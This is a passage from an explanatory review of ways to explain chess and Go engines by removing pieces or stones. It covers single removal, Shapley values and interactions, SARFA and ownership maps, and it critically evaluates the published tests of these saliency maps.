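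Finally, the mask applies to the whole policy rather than to a single move. If the network gives weight to an attack on the king and a pawn capture on the other side of the board, the map can highlight the pieces needed for both. A learned mask can show which parts of the board the copy needs to predict its moves in general, but it can't separate the reasons for the chosen move from the reasons for the alternatives. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest tying the mask to a single move in future work.

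## Removing several pieces at once

Removing one piece at a time gives misleading scores to pieces that depend on each other or can replace each other. Suppose White can play the queen to g7, next to Black's king on g8, and a bishop on b2 guards g7. The move is mate because the king cannot capture the queen. If the position scores 1 when the move is mate and 0 otherwise, removing either the queen or the bishop lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each piece therefore gets 1 point, for a total of 2, although the full position scores only 1.

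If Black now has knights on e8 and f5, either could capture the queen on g7. The position scores 1 if Black avoids mate. Removing one knight leaves the score at 1 because the other still guards g7, so each knight gets 0. White mates if both are removed, but a reader of the map would think that Black could do without them.

### The Shapley value

An analyst can correct both errors by evaluating the position with every possible subset of the pieces. The subset left on the board is called a *coalition*, and v(S) is the score of the position with only coalition S present. The *Shapley value* of a piece is the average change in the score when that piece is added, over all possible orders of putting the pieces back one at a time. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953.

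In the first example, whichever of the queen and bishop is added second contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. With the knights, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each also has a value of 1/2. The values now sum to 1 in both examples.

For n pieces, the Shapley value of piece i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

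where the sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S arrive before i.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, so any two parties have the majority needed to pass a law. When all three vote in favour, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so single removal gives each party a value of 0. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each, because the party with 2 seats is as useful to a partner as either of the large ones.

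The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the credit that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the difference between the full score and the score with no pieces.
- Two pieces that always make the same contribution get the same value.
- A piece that never changes the score gets 0.
- If the analyst adds two scores together, each piece's values add together too.

### Interactions

The queen and bishop get the same Shapley values as the two knights, although White needs both attackers and Black needs only one defender. To tell these cases apart, the analyst can calculate the *interaction* between two pieces, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not explain:

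d(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

For the queen and bishop this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, because neither achieves anything alone. For the knights it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either one is enough alone. The interaction is positive when the pieces depend on each other and negative when they are redundant.

The general version, for a group of any size, is the *Harsanyi dividend*, named after the economist John Harsanyi:

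d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where T runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. The Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among its members. Each knight, for example, has a dividend of 1 on its own and half of the pair's −1, which gives 1/2.

### The back-rank mate again

In the back-rank position, Black's knight on c7 guards e8, and the pawns on f7, g7 and h7 block the king's escape. The knight and the three pawns are the removable pieces, and the position scores 1 if White's Re8 is mate and 0 otherwise. Of the 16 coalitions, only the one with all three pawns and no knight scores 1.

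The knight changes the score only if it arrives after all three pawns, which happens in 6 of the 24 orders. It then lowers the score by 1, so its Shapley value is −1/4. A pawn raises the score by 1 if it arrives after the other two pawns but before the knight, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders.

| Piece | Single removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Knight on c7 | −1 | −1/4 |
| Pawn on f7 | 0 | +1/12 |
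| Pawn on g7 | 0 | +1/12 |
| Pawn on h7 | 0 | +1/12 |

The Shapley values add up to 0 because Re8 is not mate with all four pieces on the board or with none of them.

Single removal is more useful to a player choosing a move. The knight's −1 means White could mate at once if the knight were gone, so White should look for a way to capture it or drive it off. The Shapley value of −1/4 does not describe anything that could happen in the game, but Shapley values are more useful to a student who wants to know where the danger comes from, because they show that Black's own pawns help White.

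The dividends explain the position best. Only two are nonzero: +1 for the three pawns together, and −1 for the pawns and the knight together. This means the pawns make the mate possible and the knight prevents it. Four pieces form only 15 groups to check, but 14 pieces form 16,383, far too many for a map to display.

The Shapley values also depend on which pieces the analyst makes removable and how they are grouped. If White's rook is removable too, the knight gets −1/5, and the rook and each pawn get +1/20. If the analyst instead treats the three pawns as a single unit, the unit gets +1/2 and the knight −1/2, so the pawns' combined share doubles from 1/4. A plain average over all coalitions, called the Banzhaf value, gives the knight −1/8 and each pawn +1/8. Those values add up to 1/4, although the total to be divided is 0.

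An experiment with another board game supports using the two methods for different purposes. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Breakthrough, in which the first player to get a piece to the far side wins. When the program played against itself from positions its network rated as level, the player to move won 51% of the games. Deleting the piece that single removal ranked highest cut this to 31%, while deleting the piece with the highest Shapley value cut it to 38%, so single removal was better at finding the piece the player most needed. Deleting the lowest-ranked piece gave a win rate of 46% with single removal and 58% with Shapley values, so the Shapley ranking was better at finding a piece the player could do without.

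### Shapley values for an engine's evaluation

Spinnato applies the method to chess with SHAP, a widely used software package for estimating Shapley values. Every piece except the kings can be removed. The score v(S) is White's expected score, which he calculates from Stockfish's centipawn evaluation with the Lichess formula. Using centipawns directly would be a poor choice because they have no upper limit and engines represent a forced mate by an arbitrary large number.

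With only the kings left, the game is a draw, so the base value is 0.5. The pieces' Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual evaluation and 0.5. If White's expected score is 0.80, for instance, they add up to +0.30.

Spinnato's simplest example has three removable pieces. White has a king on f3 and rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a king on c7 and a queen on c6, and it is White's turn. Stockfish's evaluations of the eight coalitions are:

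| Pieces besides the kings | White's expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook on e3 and queen | 28.3% |
| Rook on e4 and queen | 27.7% |
| All three | 50% |

The e3 rook adds 48 percentage points if it is placed first, 1.4 if only the other rook is already there, 26.6 if only the queen is there, and 22.3 if it is placed last. It comes first in a third of the orders, last in another third, and in each of the two middle cases in a sixth, so its average is about 28 points, or +0.28. The e4 rook also gets +0.28 and the queen gets −0.56, so the three values sum to exactly zero, as they should in a level position. Removing one piece at a time gives +0.223, +0.217 and −0.497, which sum to −0.057.

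In the table, without the queen, one rook already wins, so a second rook adds almost nothing and the two appear to duplicate each other. Part of this apparent duplication comes from using percentages. Two pieces worth exactly 500 centipawns each, with no effect on each other, would raise a level evaluation to 86% separately and 98% together. Their interaction would be about −0.25 on the percentage scale and 0 in centipawns.

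### Trapped and pinned pieces

In one of Spinnato's examples, each side has a rook and several pawns. White's rook on b2 is free to move, while Black's rook on b5 is blocked in, partly by Black's pawns on a5 and b6. White's rook gets +0.56 and Black's −0.32, and Spinnato attributes the gap to the black rook's lack of mobility.

This is plausible, but the example does not prove it. White is winning with an expected score of 0.975, so the Shapley values of all the pieces must add up to about +0.48, and the winner's pieces will tend to have larger values for that reason alone. Spinnato's two comparisons of a bishop with a knight have the same weakness. The bishop has the higher value where its owner is winning (0.36 against 0.26), and so does the knight (0.40 against 0.27). A better test would be to move the black rook to an open square and recalculate the values.

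The averaging probably also makes the trapped rook look better than it is. The rook is added after both the a5 and b6 pawns in only a third of the orders. In the others, at least one of those pawns is missing when the rook is added, so the rook has more freedom than in the game.

The example with the pinned queens has only four removable pieces. White's queen gets +0.58, the bishop that pins Black's queen gets +0.41, Black's rook gets −0.27, and Black's pinned queen gets −0.23. The pinned queen is therefore worth less to Black than the rook, although a queen normally counts for nearly twice as much. Removing the queen puts Black's king in check from the bishop, so in half of the comparisons behind the queen's value the program also gives Black the move. The queen's low value reflects this change of turn as well as the pin.

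A piece with a low value can still matter. Spinnato presents a mate puzzle in which White has a queen on e1, a rook on c7, a pawn on b7, a knight on a7 and a king on e8, against a king on b8 and a rook on a8. The knight gets only +0.02, and he suggests that a solver could ignore it. His solution starts with queen to b4. If Black's king then captures the rook on c7, White's pawn can capture on a8 and promote to a knight, giving mate. That mate works only because the knight on a7 guards c6 and c8.

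The knight's value is low partly because a knight cannot force mate alone and adds little when White already has a queen or rook. The knight would probably get a low value on most other squares too.

### Comparing two engines

Shapley values can also show where two engines disagree. Spinnato compared Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero on a position from a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish gave White an expected score of 0.906 and Leela 0.671. These are the values of the most important pieces:

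| Piece | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| White queen, f4 | +0.58 | +0.56 |
| White rook, f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Black queen, h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 |

Spinnato sees the main disagreement in the rook and the black queen, since Stockfish rates the rook higher while Leela rates them equally. But the engines differ by only 0.06 on the rook and 0.05 on the queen, and he reports no margins of error. Their agreement is more noticeable, as both rate Black's queen far below White's. Black's queen is shut in the corner, and its only two moves would lose it for a rook or a pawn.

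### The cost of coalitions

Each additional removable piece doubles the number of coalitions. Fourteen pieces give 16,384 coalitions, and the 30 removable pieces on a full board give more than a billion. Evaluating a billion positions one after another, at a tenth of a second each, would take over three years.

Programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample. In the procedure that Pálsson describes, the program adds the pieces one by one in a random order and records how much each changes the score. It repeats this for many orders and averages each piece's changes. With 14 pieces, one order takes 15 evaluations, so 10,000 evaluations would cover about 660 orders. For a yes-or-no score like the one for Re8, a typical run of that size would estimate a value of 1/12 to within about 0.01.

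Spinnato limits the sample to 10,000 altered positions per board and gives Stockfish 17.1 a tenth of a second for each. He puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, and analysing a board of that size took roughly five minutes on a laptop. Running 10,000 such searches one after another would take nearly 17 minutes, so the program must have evaluated fewer positions, run several searches at once or ended some early. The position in the engine comparison has 16 removable pieces and therefore 65,536 coalitions, of which the sample covered less than a sixth.

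Most middlegames have more than 14 pieces, so the method currently works mainly for endgames and sparse puzzles. Spinnato suggests removing pieces in groups. This would help, but grouping changes the values, as it does for the three back-rank pawns. Another option is to train a network to predict Shapley values. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with FastSVERL, which estimates them in a single pass. Nobody appears to have tried it on chess pieces, and it would add the network's own errors to the engine's.

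### What the average represents

The Shapley formula gives each coalition size the same total weight. If a board has 14 removable pieces, the effect of taking a piece off the actual position gets only a fourteenth of the weight in that piece's value. The effect of adding the piece to a board with only the two kings counts just as much, although that position may have nothing to do with the game.

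Removing the pawn on f4, which blocks its own rook, changes White's expected score by 0.97. Because the board has nine removable pieces, this change contributes only −0.11 to the pawn's value of −0.16. The rest comes from positions where other pieces are also missing. With 14 removable pieces, the same change would contribute only −0.07.

Spinnato has not tested the values as teaching aids and leaves a controlled study with learners to future work.

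*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) calculated Shapley values for concepts rather than pieces, measuring how much each concept helped predict Stockfish's evaluations across many positions. Material helped most. The programmers' definition of king safety helped much less in predicting the neural network's evaluations (0.019) than those of the older hand-written formula (0.086).

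### Shapley values for a chosen move

Spinnato's values explain the engine's evaluation of a position, not its choice of move. In the example with the pinned queens, the best move is a quiet one by White's king, but the king has no assigned value.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) gives an extreme example from tic-tac-toe. Two perfect players always draw, so the evaluation is 0 in every position that arises between them. Every square therefore gets a Shapley value of 0, even when the opponent's two marks in a row leave the player only one move that avoids a loss.

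In the Shapley formula, v(S) doesn't have to be an evaluation. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues use the probability that the program chooses a particular action. To hide a feature, they average this probability over all the situations the program encounters that match the features still visible. They tested the method on Minesweeper with a 4-by-4 grid and two hidden mines. The number on one opened square was enough to locate the second mine, and this square got the highest value for the program's next move. The values for the program's estimate of its result followed a more general pattern, in which opened squares were good and unopened squares bad.

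In *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) did something similar for Connect Four, a game in which players drop coloured discs into columns. They trained networks with the colours of some discs hidden. The input still showed which cells were full, and therefore which moves were legal. They could then estimate Shapley values for a chosen move using only the kind of incomplete board used in training.

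Training with hidden colours made the networks weaker. Against an opponent that ran 1,000 search simulations per move, a network trained on full information won 94% of its games. One trained with up to half the colours hidden won 66%, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 47%. Wäldchen and colleagues used the network trained with up to half hidden to compare explanation methods. Beechey and colleagues object that a true Shapley value needs every coalition, including those with most of the information missing.

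No one seems to have published a version of this for chess pieces. Wäldchen and colleagues avoided chess because its legal moves depend on the type and colour of each piece. An analyst removing pieces would have to keep the kings and the moving piece on the board, as the back-rank calculation does with White's rook. The moving piece would then have no value of its own, and the move would still be illegal in some coalitions.

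An analyst could use SARFA's share for the chosen move as v(S), but this would require a Q-value for every legal move in every coalition. Using the difference in Q-value between the chosen move and one alternative would require only two Q-values per coalition. The Shapley values would then show which pieces make the engine prefer one move to the other. In the example where White plays Bb6, White's queen would get a value near 0 against the alternative Bb4, as long as it helps both moves equally. The black pawn on c6 would get a positive value because it makes Bb4 worse. Puri and colleagues want to leave that pawn off the map, but it is a good reason to prefer Bb6 to Bb4 in particular.

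## Removing stones in Go

Removing stones from a legal Go position always leaves a legal position, whereas removing a chess piece can expose a king or leave a castling right without a rook. The difficulty in Go is that one stone can decide a fight far away, and dozens of stones can serve the same purpose.

### Why every removal is legal

*Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) calls a position legal if every chain has at least one liberty. Removing a stone from a legal position leaves its point, p, empty.

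Chains that did not contain the stone keep all their liberties, because removing the stone fills no empty point. Those next to p, the point it occupied, also gain p as a liberty.

The removed stone's own chain may vanish, stay in one piece or break into as many as four. Before the removal, a path of connected stones led from each remaining stone in the chain to p. The last stone on that path before p is next to p and belongs to the same piece as the stone where the path started. Since p is now empty, every piece has a liberty, and the position is legal.

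The analyst can remove any set of stones, even all of them, and the position stays legal. Every coalition of stones in a Shapley calculation is therefore a legal position, whereas in chess the kings must stay on the board.

These positions also meet the stricter definition of legality, which requires that a game can reach them. The players can place the stones on an empty board in any order, passing when necessary. Every position along the way is legal, so no stone is captured, and the number of stones keeps growing, so no position repeats.

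Adding or recolouring stones can make a legal position illegal. Only about 1.2% of all arrangements of black stones, white stones and empty points on a 19-by-19 board are legal.

The empty board is a valid baseline, but it can favor one player. Black moves first, and White receives extra points, called *komi*, in return (7.5 in an example in Hayward's *Go Basics*, 2022). If it is White's turn in the position under study, the empty-board baseline gives White both the komi and the first move.

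### What can still go wrong

Removing a stone leaves its owner roughly one move behind. If 7.5 points is fair compensation for moving second, a player who passes on an empty board loses about 15 points, going from 7.5 ahead on the board to 7.5 behind. An early stone's score can therefore include many points that have little to do with where the stone stands, much as a chess piece's score includes its material value.

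Removing several stones of one colour creates a bigger imbalance. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), Zhou, Tang and colleagues studied KataGo, a leading open-source engine whose training games nearly always have similar numbers of black and white stones. They found that its average evaluation levels off when one colour has far more stones, so removing more stones changes it less. Moving a stone instead of removing it avoids the imbalance. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests language models on Go, moves one black stone so that a white chain gains a liberty and is no longer under threat of capture.

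The game history causes more trouble in Go than in chess. Suppose White has just captured a stone in a ko, so Black may not retake immediately. If the analyst omits the history, the engine may evaluate the position as if Black could retake. When a large group depends on the ko, this can reverse the result. KataGo's *Analysis Engine* documentation describes how to give the engine a bare list of stones, but the list does not record the ko ban.

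Removing a stone also makes a new move possible, on the emptied point. If it is the owner's turn, they can put the stone back. That restores the original position with the opponent to move, so the owner loses at most one turn. If it is the opponent's turn, they can play on the point themselves, and the owner may lose much more. SARFA excludes this new move, as it does new moves in chess.

In Go, SARFA avoids one problem it has in chess. The analyst cannot delete the stone that makes the chosen move, because that stone is not yet on the board.

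### A ladder

In this position on a small board, X is Black, O is White, and Black is to move.

```
7  . . . . . . .
6  . . . . . O .
5  . . . . . . .
4  . . . . . . .
3  . X O . . . .
2  . . X X . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g
```

Black can attack the white stone on c3 by playing c4, which leaves it with one liberty. This threat of capture is called *atari*. White escapes to d3 and has two liberties again, but Black takes one of them by playing e3. White continues to d4, Black plays d5, and the chase zigzags up the board in a pattern called a *ladder*.

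If the analyst removes the white stone on f6, the chase continues until White reaches the edge at g6. Black then plays g7 and captures eight stones. With the stone in place, White's fleeing chain connects to it and has at least three liberties, so Black cannot give atari on the next move, and Black's own stones along the path are weak.

The f6 stone therefore saves the c3 stone without touching it. On a full-size board, two such stones can be more than a dozen lines apart.

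A network without a search cannot play out the ladder's 15 moves. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that ordinary convolutional layers use only a limited area around each point, so he added layers to KataGo that summarise the whole board. He also gave the network inputs that mark ladders. An analyst who removes a stone by editing the network's input directly has to recalculate the ladder inputs too, or they will describe the old position.

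### Eyes and cuts

An *eye* is an empty point that a group surrounds. A group with two separate eyes is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Here Black has eyes at a1 and c1. We assume that White's stones are safe and that the rest of the board is settled.

```
4  . . . . . .
3  O O O O . .
2  X X X X O .
1  . X . X O .
   a b c d e f
```

Removing the b1 stone merges the two eyes into one space of three points. If it is White's turn, White plays b1 and Black can no longer make two eyes. Removing the c2 stone cuts the stones on d1 and d2 off from the others. White then plays c2, and the group also dies. Removing any of the other four black stones also lets White kill the group.

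The group's six stones and two eyes cover eight points. If the group dies, Black loses eight points and White gains eight, a swing of 16. On White's turn, removing any one stone lets White kill the group, so each stone scores 16, for a total of 96. On Black's turn, each stone scores 0 because Black can put the missing stone back. An analyst comparing maps from different turns could easily mistake this difference for a change in the group's importance.

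### Solid chains

The opposite problem arises when a chain can survive the loss of any one stone. Suppose Black fills a corner block six points wide and three high, except for eyes at a1 and d1, and White surrounds it. If any one black stone is removed, White cannot kill the chain, even by moving first. Removing an inner stone only enlarges an eye or creates another. Removing an outer stone lets White take one point, which changes the score by 2.

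The 16 stones therefore score between 0 and 2 points each, although the chain holds 18 points and losing it would change the score by 36. The map would barely show the chain, even though it could decide a close game.

Removing the whole chain would show how important it is. The resulting position is legal, and the chain is a natural unit to remove because Go players capture whole chains. But Black would have 16 fewer stones, an imbalance that was rare in KataGo's training. Black might also have room to build a new living group in the emptied corner, and the score would then understate the chain's importance.

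Like single stones, chains are not always the right unit to remove, because several chains may share two eyes and removing one can kill the others. An analyst could compare the scores for single stones, chains and whole groups to see at which level the effect appears.

### SARFA's Go example

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on MiniGo, an open-source program based on the AlphaGo family. In their example, four white stones threaten three black stones in the top left corner. Black plays below the white stones to begin surrounding them. Several turns later, Black captures them and saves the three black stones.

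The map based on Greydanus and colleagues' method highlights almost every stone on the board, while the one based on Iyer and colleagues' method highlights only a few. SARFA's map fits the explanation of the move best because it highlights the four white stones and the nearby black stones that could help capture them.

Puri and colleagues illustrate SARFA in Go with a single position, chosen from a set of puzzles, and report no measurements for the game. SARFA's softmax over small Q-values is also flatter in Go than in chess, because Go has more legal moves. For example, on AlphaZero's scale of −1 (loss) to 1 (win), if one move wins and 299 others lose, a stone scores only 0.04 even when removing it makes the winning move lose too.

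As with the queen sacrifice in chess, the map doesn't show the sequence of moves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) leave the stones in place and compare positions several moves after the chosen move with positions after an alternative.

### Which stones work with a new move

In *Explaining AlphaGo*, Ling, Ma and colleagues (2019) looked for the stones that work together with the one just played. They studied ELF OpenGo, an open-source program with a design similar to AlphaGo Zero's. They ran its value network, which predicts the winner, with and without the new stone, then found the internal numbers that changed and traced them back to the other stones on the board. They explained the network's raw score, before it is converted to a winning probability.

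The method therefore removes only the new stone. It scores the other stones from the network's internal numbers, without testing what happens when those stones are removed.

Ling and colleagues also trained networks to copy the original using only part of the board. Four of these networks each received an area of 13 by 13 points, and nine each received an area of 10 by 10. The final map combined the original network's map with the maps from the most relevant area of each size. The copies received no earlier positions, which avoids the history problem, but part of the final map explains a copy rather than the original network, as with a learned mask.

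Four-dan players marked how strongly each stone worked with or against the new one. Their marks and the maps had a Jaccard similarity of 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. Under the usual formula for weighted maps, about 53% of the weight fell on the same stones. Ling and colleagues do not compare this with a simple rule such as highlighting the nearest stones, so it is hard to say how good the result is.

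The players rated the maps 3.7 out of 5, between "acceptable" and "good". They also suggested reasons for the highlighted stones, for example that a white stone mattered because the new black stone was about to capture it. But finding a reason for a highlighted stone is easier than predicting which stones a map will highlight, so the rating is weak evidence that the maps show how the network works.

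### Interactions between stones

Zhou and colleagues removed stones in combination. They took positions from games that KataGo played against itself and selected five white and five black stones in each. They then ran the value network on all 1,024 combinations of those ten stones, leaving every other stone in place. They converted White's winning probability p to log-odds:

v = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 for a level position and has no upper or lower limit.

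The researchers first calculated Harsanyi dividends, which they call AND interactions because each takes effect only when all its stones are present. They then added OR interactions, each of which takes effect when at least one of its stones is present. For example, describing the effect of the two chess knights that could each guard g7 takes three AND interactions but only one OR interaction of +1.

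More than 90% of the interactions were small, leaving about 100 to 250 to explain each position. This small number is a more important finding than a close match to the network's outputs, which would not be surprising by itself because the method has about 2,000 interactions available to describe 1,024 outputs.

Zhou and colleagues made several corrections to get simple interactions. KataGo's evaluations level off, which had produced many complex interactions, so they subtracted a learned amount for each imbalance between the colours. They also penalised interactions among six or more stones. Noise is also a problem, because an interaction among all ten stones combines 1,024 outputs. If the errors in those outputs are independent and equally large, the interaction's error is 32 times that of one output. To limit this, the method can adjust each output by up to 0.38, enough to move an even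 position to a 59% chance of winning.

Even 100 interactions are too many for a player to study, so Zhou and colleagues looked for sets of stones that appeared in many of them. With guidance from professional players, they marked 50 such sets and calculated how much each helped White.

The professionals agreed with some of the results. In one position, adding a white stone to a set lowered the set's value for White, and the players also considered that stone a wasted move. Other results confused them. One set of three stones scored +1.00 for White, while another set that shared two of those stones scored −1.15. From a level position, those scores would give White winning chances of 73% and 24%. In another position, the network gave a black stone a low value although the players considered it valuable.

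Zhou and colleagues hope that players can learn new ideas from such conflicts. The conflicts could also come from the network's errors on unusual boards or from the corrections. One could test this by turning a surprising result into a recommended move and checking whether it holds up in a long search. The professionals co-wrote the paper, so their agreement is not an independent check.

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023; conference version 2025) examines when a set of stones can count as a unit. It gives the set a share of every interaction that contains all its stones. For example, a set of two stones gets half of a four-stone interaction. The set's value differs from the sum of its stones' Shapley values when other interactions contain only some of its stones.

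This can test whether a network treats a chain as a unit. The two calculations agree if each interaction contains either the whole chain or none of it. They may differ if one end of the chain also takes part in a separate fight. Zheng and colleagues applied the method to Go and report that the results fit players' understanding and suggest new interpretations of standard opening patterns.

### Mapping the effect point by point

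The scores so far reduce each altered position to one number. KataGo can also predict who will own each point at the end of the game, because Wu trained the network on the final owner of every point. This *ownership map* can use a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and the sum of its values estimates the score before komi.

Subtracting the ownership map after a removal from the original map shows where the stone made a difference. In the ladder, removing the white stone on f6 should change the predicted owner of c3. In the corner with six black stones, removing one on White's turn should change all eight points from nearly +1 to nearly −1, which accounts for the swing of 16. If a stone gains ten points on one side of the board and loses ten on the other, its total score is zero, but the ownership map would show both effects.

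*Analysis Engine* lists ownership as an optional output that doubles memory use and slightly slows the program. The forum post *Predicted ownership heatmaps* warns that ownership has a small weight in training, so the map may not be entirely accurate. The map also reflects later moves that the network predicts. In one example from the post, an empty point near a lone black stone appears as probable White territory because White usually plays there next. A change in ownership may therefore reflect a different predicted move.

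No one appears to have published a study of ownership maps after removing stones. In the closest study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) add stones instead of removing them. They place a stone on a random empty point for the player whose turn it is, run KataGo again, and measure how the average ownership changes around each chain and in each contested area. They repeat this many times to find chains whose fates are linked.

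For each added stone, the method multiplies the changes in ownership around two chains. If ownership shifts by 0.4 around one and 0.3 around the other, the product is 0.12. The product is positive when both shifts favour the same player and negative when they favour opposite players. The strength of the link between the chains depends on the absolute value of the average product, the distance between the chains, and their numbers of liberties.

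An analyst could use the same calculation with removed stones to show which existing stones connect two fights. But positive and negative products can cancel, so two closely connected chains may appear unrelated. Keeping a separate ownership map for each removal would avoid this.

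## How the maps have been tested

Researchers have tested saliency maps against two standards. The first is whether a map highlights the pieces that strong players consider important. The second, called *faithfulness*, is whether it highlights the pieces that the engine's choice depended on.

A map can describe the network accurately and still look wrong to a chess expert, or the reverse. Suppose a network has learned that a queen sacrifice on h7 usually works against a castled king, and plays it without taking account of the bishop that guards g6. A chess teacher would expect the map to highlight the bishop, but a faithful map would leave it uncoloured. Huber and colleagues point out that most tests of maps for game-playing programs have relied on people, and that such tests may only measure how convincing the maps look.

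### Agreement with experts

Puri and colleagues put together 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces they considered important to that move, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. The researchers then scored the pieces in each puzzle with SARFA and the two earlier methods, one by Greydanus and colleagues and the other by Iyer and colleagues.

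The measure of success is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92 and did better than both earlier scores. A puzzle with 5 important pieces and 20 others has 100 pairs of one important and one unimportant piece, and at 0.92 a map would put about 8 of them in the wrong order.

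This is a good result, but it depends on whether empty squares count as unimportant, which the paper doesn't specify. If they do, the task is much easier, because an empty square always scores 0. On a board with 5 important pieces, 15 other pieces and 44 empty squares, a map that ranked the important pieces above the other pieces only 70% of the time would still reach 0.92 if every important piece scored above 0.

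Experts would nearly always mark the piece that makes the move, and SARFA can score that piece only by convention. They would often mark a king under attack, which SARFA can't score at all. The paper also doesn't report how often the three experts agreed. If they often disagreed, 0.92 may be close to the best any map could achieve.

*Chess Saliency Dataset*, the project's page about these puzzles, describes this as a comparison with "what experts actually pay attention to". But the experts were asked about importance, and their answers may differ from what they look at while solving a puzzle.

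Puri and colleagues used the same puzzles to test the parts of the SARFA formula. The harmonic mean of specificity and relevance did better than either term alone, and better than their average, geometric mean or minimum. Its advantage over specificity alone suggests that the relevance term helps on these puzzles, despite the weaknesses in the formula. The comparison with relevance alone means little, because that term gives its top score to any piece whose removal changes nothing. If the harmonic mean was chosen because it did best on these 100 puzzles, the score of 0.92 is slightly inflated.

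Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps are stable. For each puzzle, they removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant, made a new map, and compared it with the experts' marks again. They then did the same with a random piece that SARFA had scored as unimportant. The AUC was 0.92 both times.

The maps therefore agree with the experts about equally well when a piece irrelevant to the move is missing. This check doesn't show that the maps are faithful, and the paper doesn't report whether Stockfish still chose the same move on the altered boards. Even a good map should sometimes change when a piece is removed. If two black knights both guard g7, removing one makes the other essential, so the map should change a great deal.

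All of these results measure how well the maps agree with people. They also give some indirect evidence about the engine, because a forced mate works for the same reasons whoever finds it, and Stockfish 10 found its moves by searching. The inference is weaker for a network run without search, because it may find the right move by recognising a pattern.

### A study with chess players

Puri and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people solve puzzles. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 each received 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map from one of the three methods.

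| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

Players did best with SARFA and did worse with the other two kinds of map than with none. With Iyer and colleagues' maps, they solved fewer than half as many puzzles as they did unaided and took about 25 seconds longer on each. The paper's text describes those maps as "marginally better" than none, so either that sentence or the paper's table must be wrong.

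The paper's introduction says that SARFA improves accuracy by nearly 25% and reduces the time by 31% "over existing approaches". Neither figure follows plainly from the table:

| SARFA compared with | Gain in accuracy | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 15.7 points | 14% |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 31.6 points | 6% |
| Iyer and colleagues | 47.8 points | 34% |

Expressing the gains in accuracy as percentages of the lower figure doesn't help, as they become 28%, 77% and 194%.

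The paper gives no error bars. If the 600 answers were independent and evenly divided, with about 150 per condition, the 95% interval for the 15.7-point gain over no map would be roughly 5 to 26 points. The true uncertainty is larger because each player answered several puzzles and some puzzles are harder than others. SARFA's advantage is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 15.7 points.

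The study also doesn't show what the players gained from the maps. The engine's move is the solution to the puzzle, so a map of that move is a hint, particularly when it highlights the piece that has to move. A board with only that piece coloured would have been a useful comparison. If players solved 70% of the puzzles with that much help, the rest of the SARFA map would add very little. The study didn't test whether players could explain the move afterwards or solve a similar puzzle without a map.

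The poor results for the other two methods suggest that players acted on what the maps showed. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. A misleading map can evidently harm a student, even if it is faithful to the engine.

### Answers from the rules of chess

Expert labels are slow to collect and partly a matter of opinion. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, generated answers by computer instead. They took 30 million positions from Lichess games, divided almost equally between checkmate, check and neither, and trained a small network to tell the three apart. It correctly classified 99.02% of 10,000 new positions.

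The program marked a set of squares as the right explanation for each position:

- For mate, it marked every piece whose removal would mean that the position was no longer mate.
- For check, it marked the starting and ending squares of all legal moves, which prove that the position isn't mate.
- For neither, it marked every square that the opponent controls, which proves that the king isn't on one of them.

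Mücke and Pfahler compared these answers with maps from several methods. One was occlusion, which here amounts to removing a piece because the network's input consists of binary piece planes. They measured the match by correlation distance (1 minus the correlation), so 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no correlation.

| Position | Occlusion's distance | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mate | 0.0485 | 0.95 |
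| Check | 0.6233 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 1.0163 | −0.02 |

Occlusion and feature ablation, which give identical results throughout, have the lowest distance for mate of any method. The next lowest is 0.2807. But the answers for mate are defined by removing pieces, so much of the agreement is built in. If an exact rule-checker replaced the network, occlusion would reproduce these answers perfectly, because it would be the same procedure that defines them.

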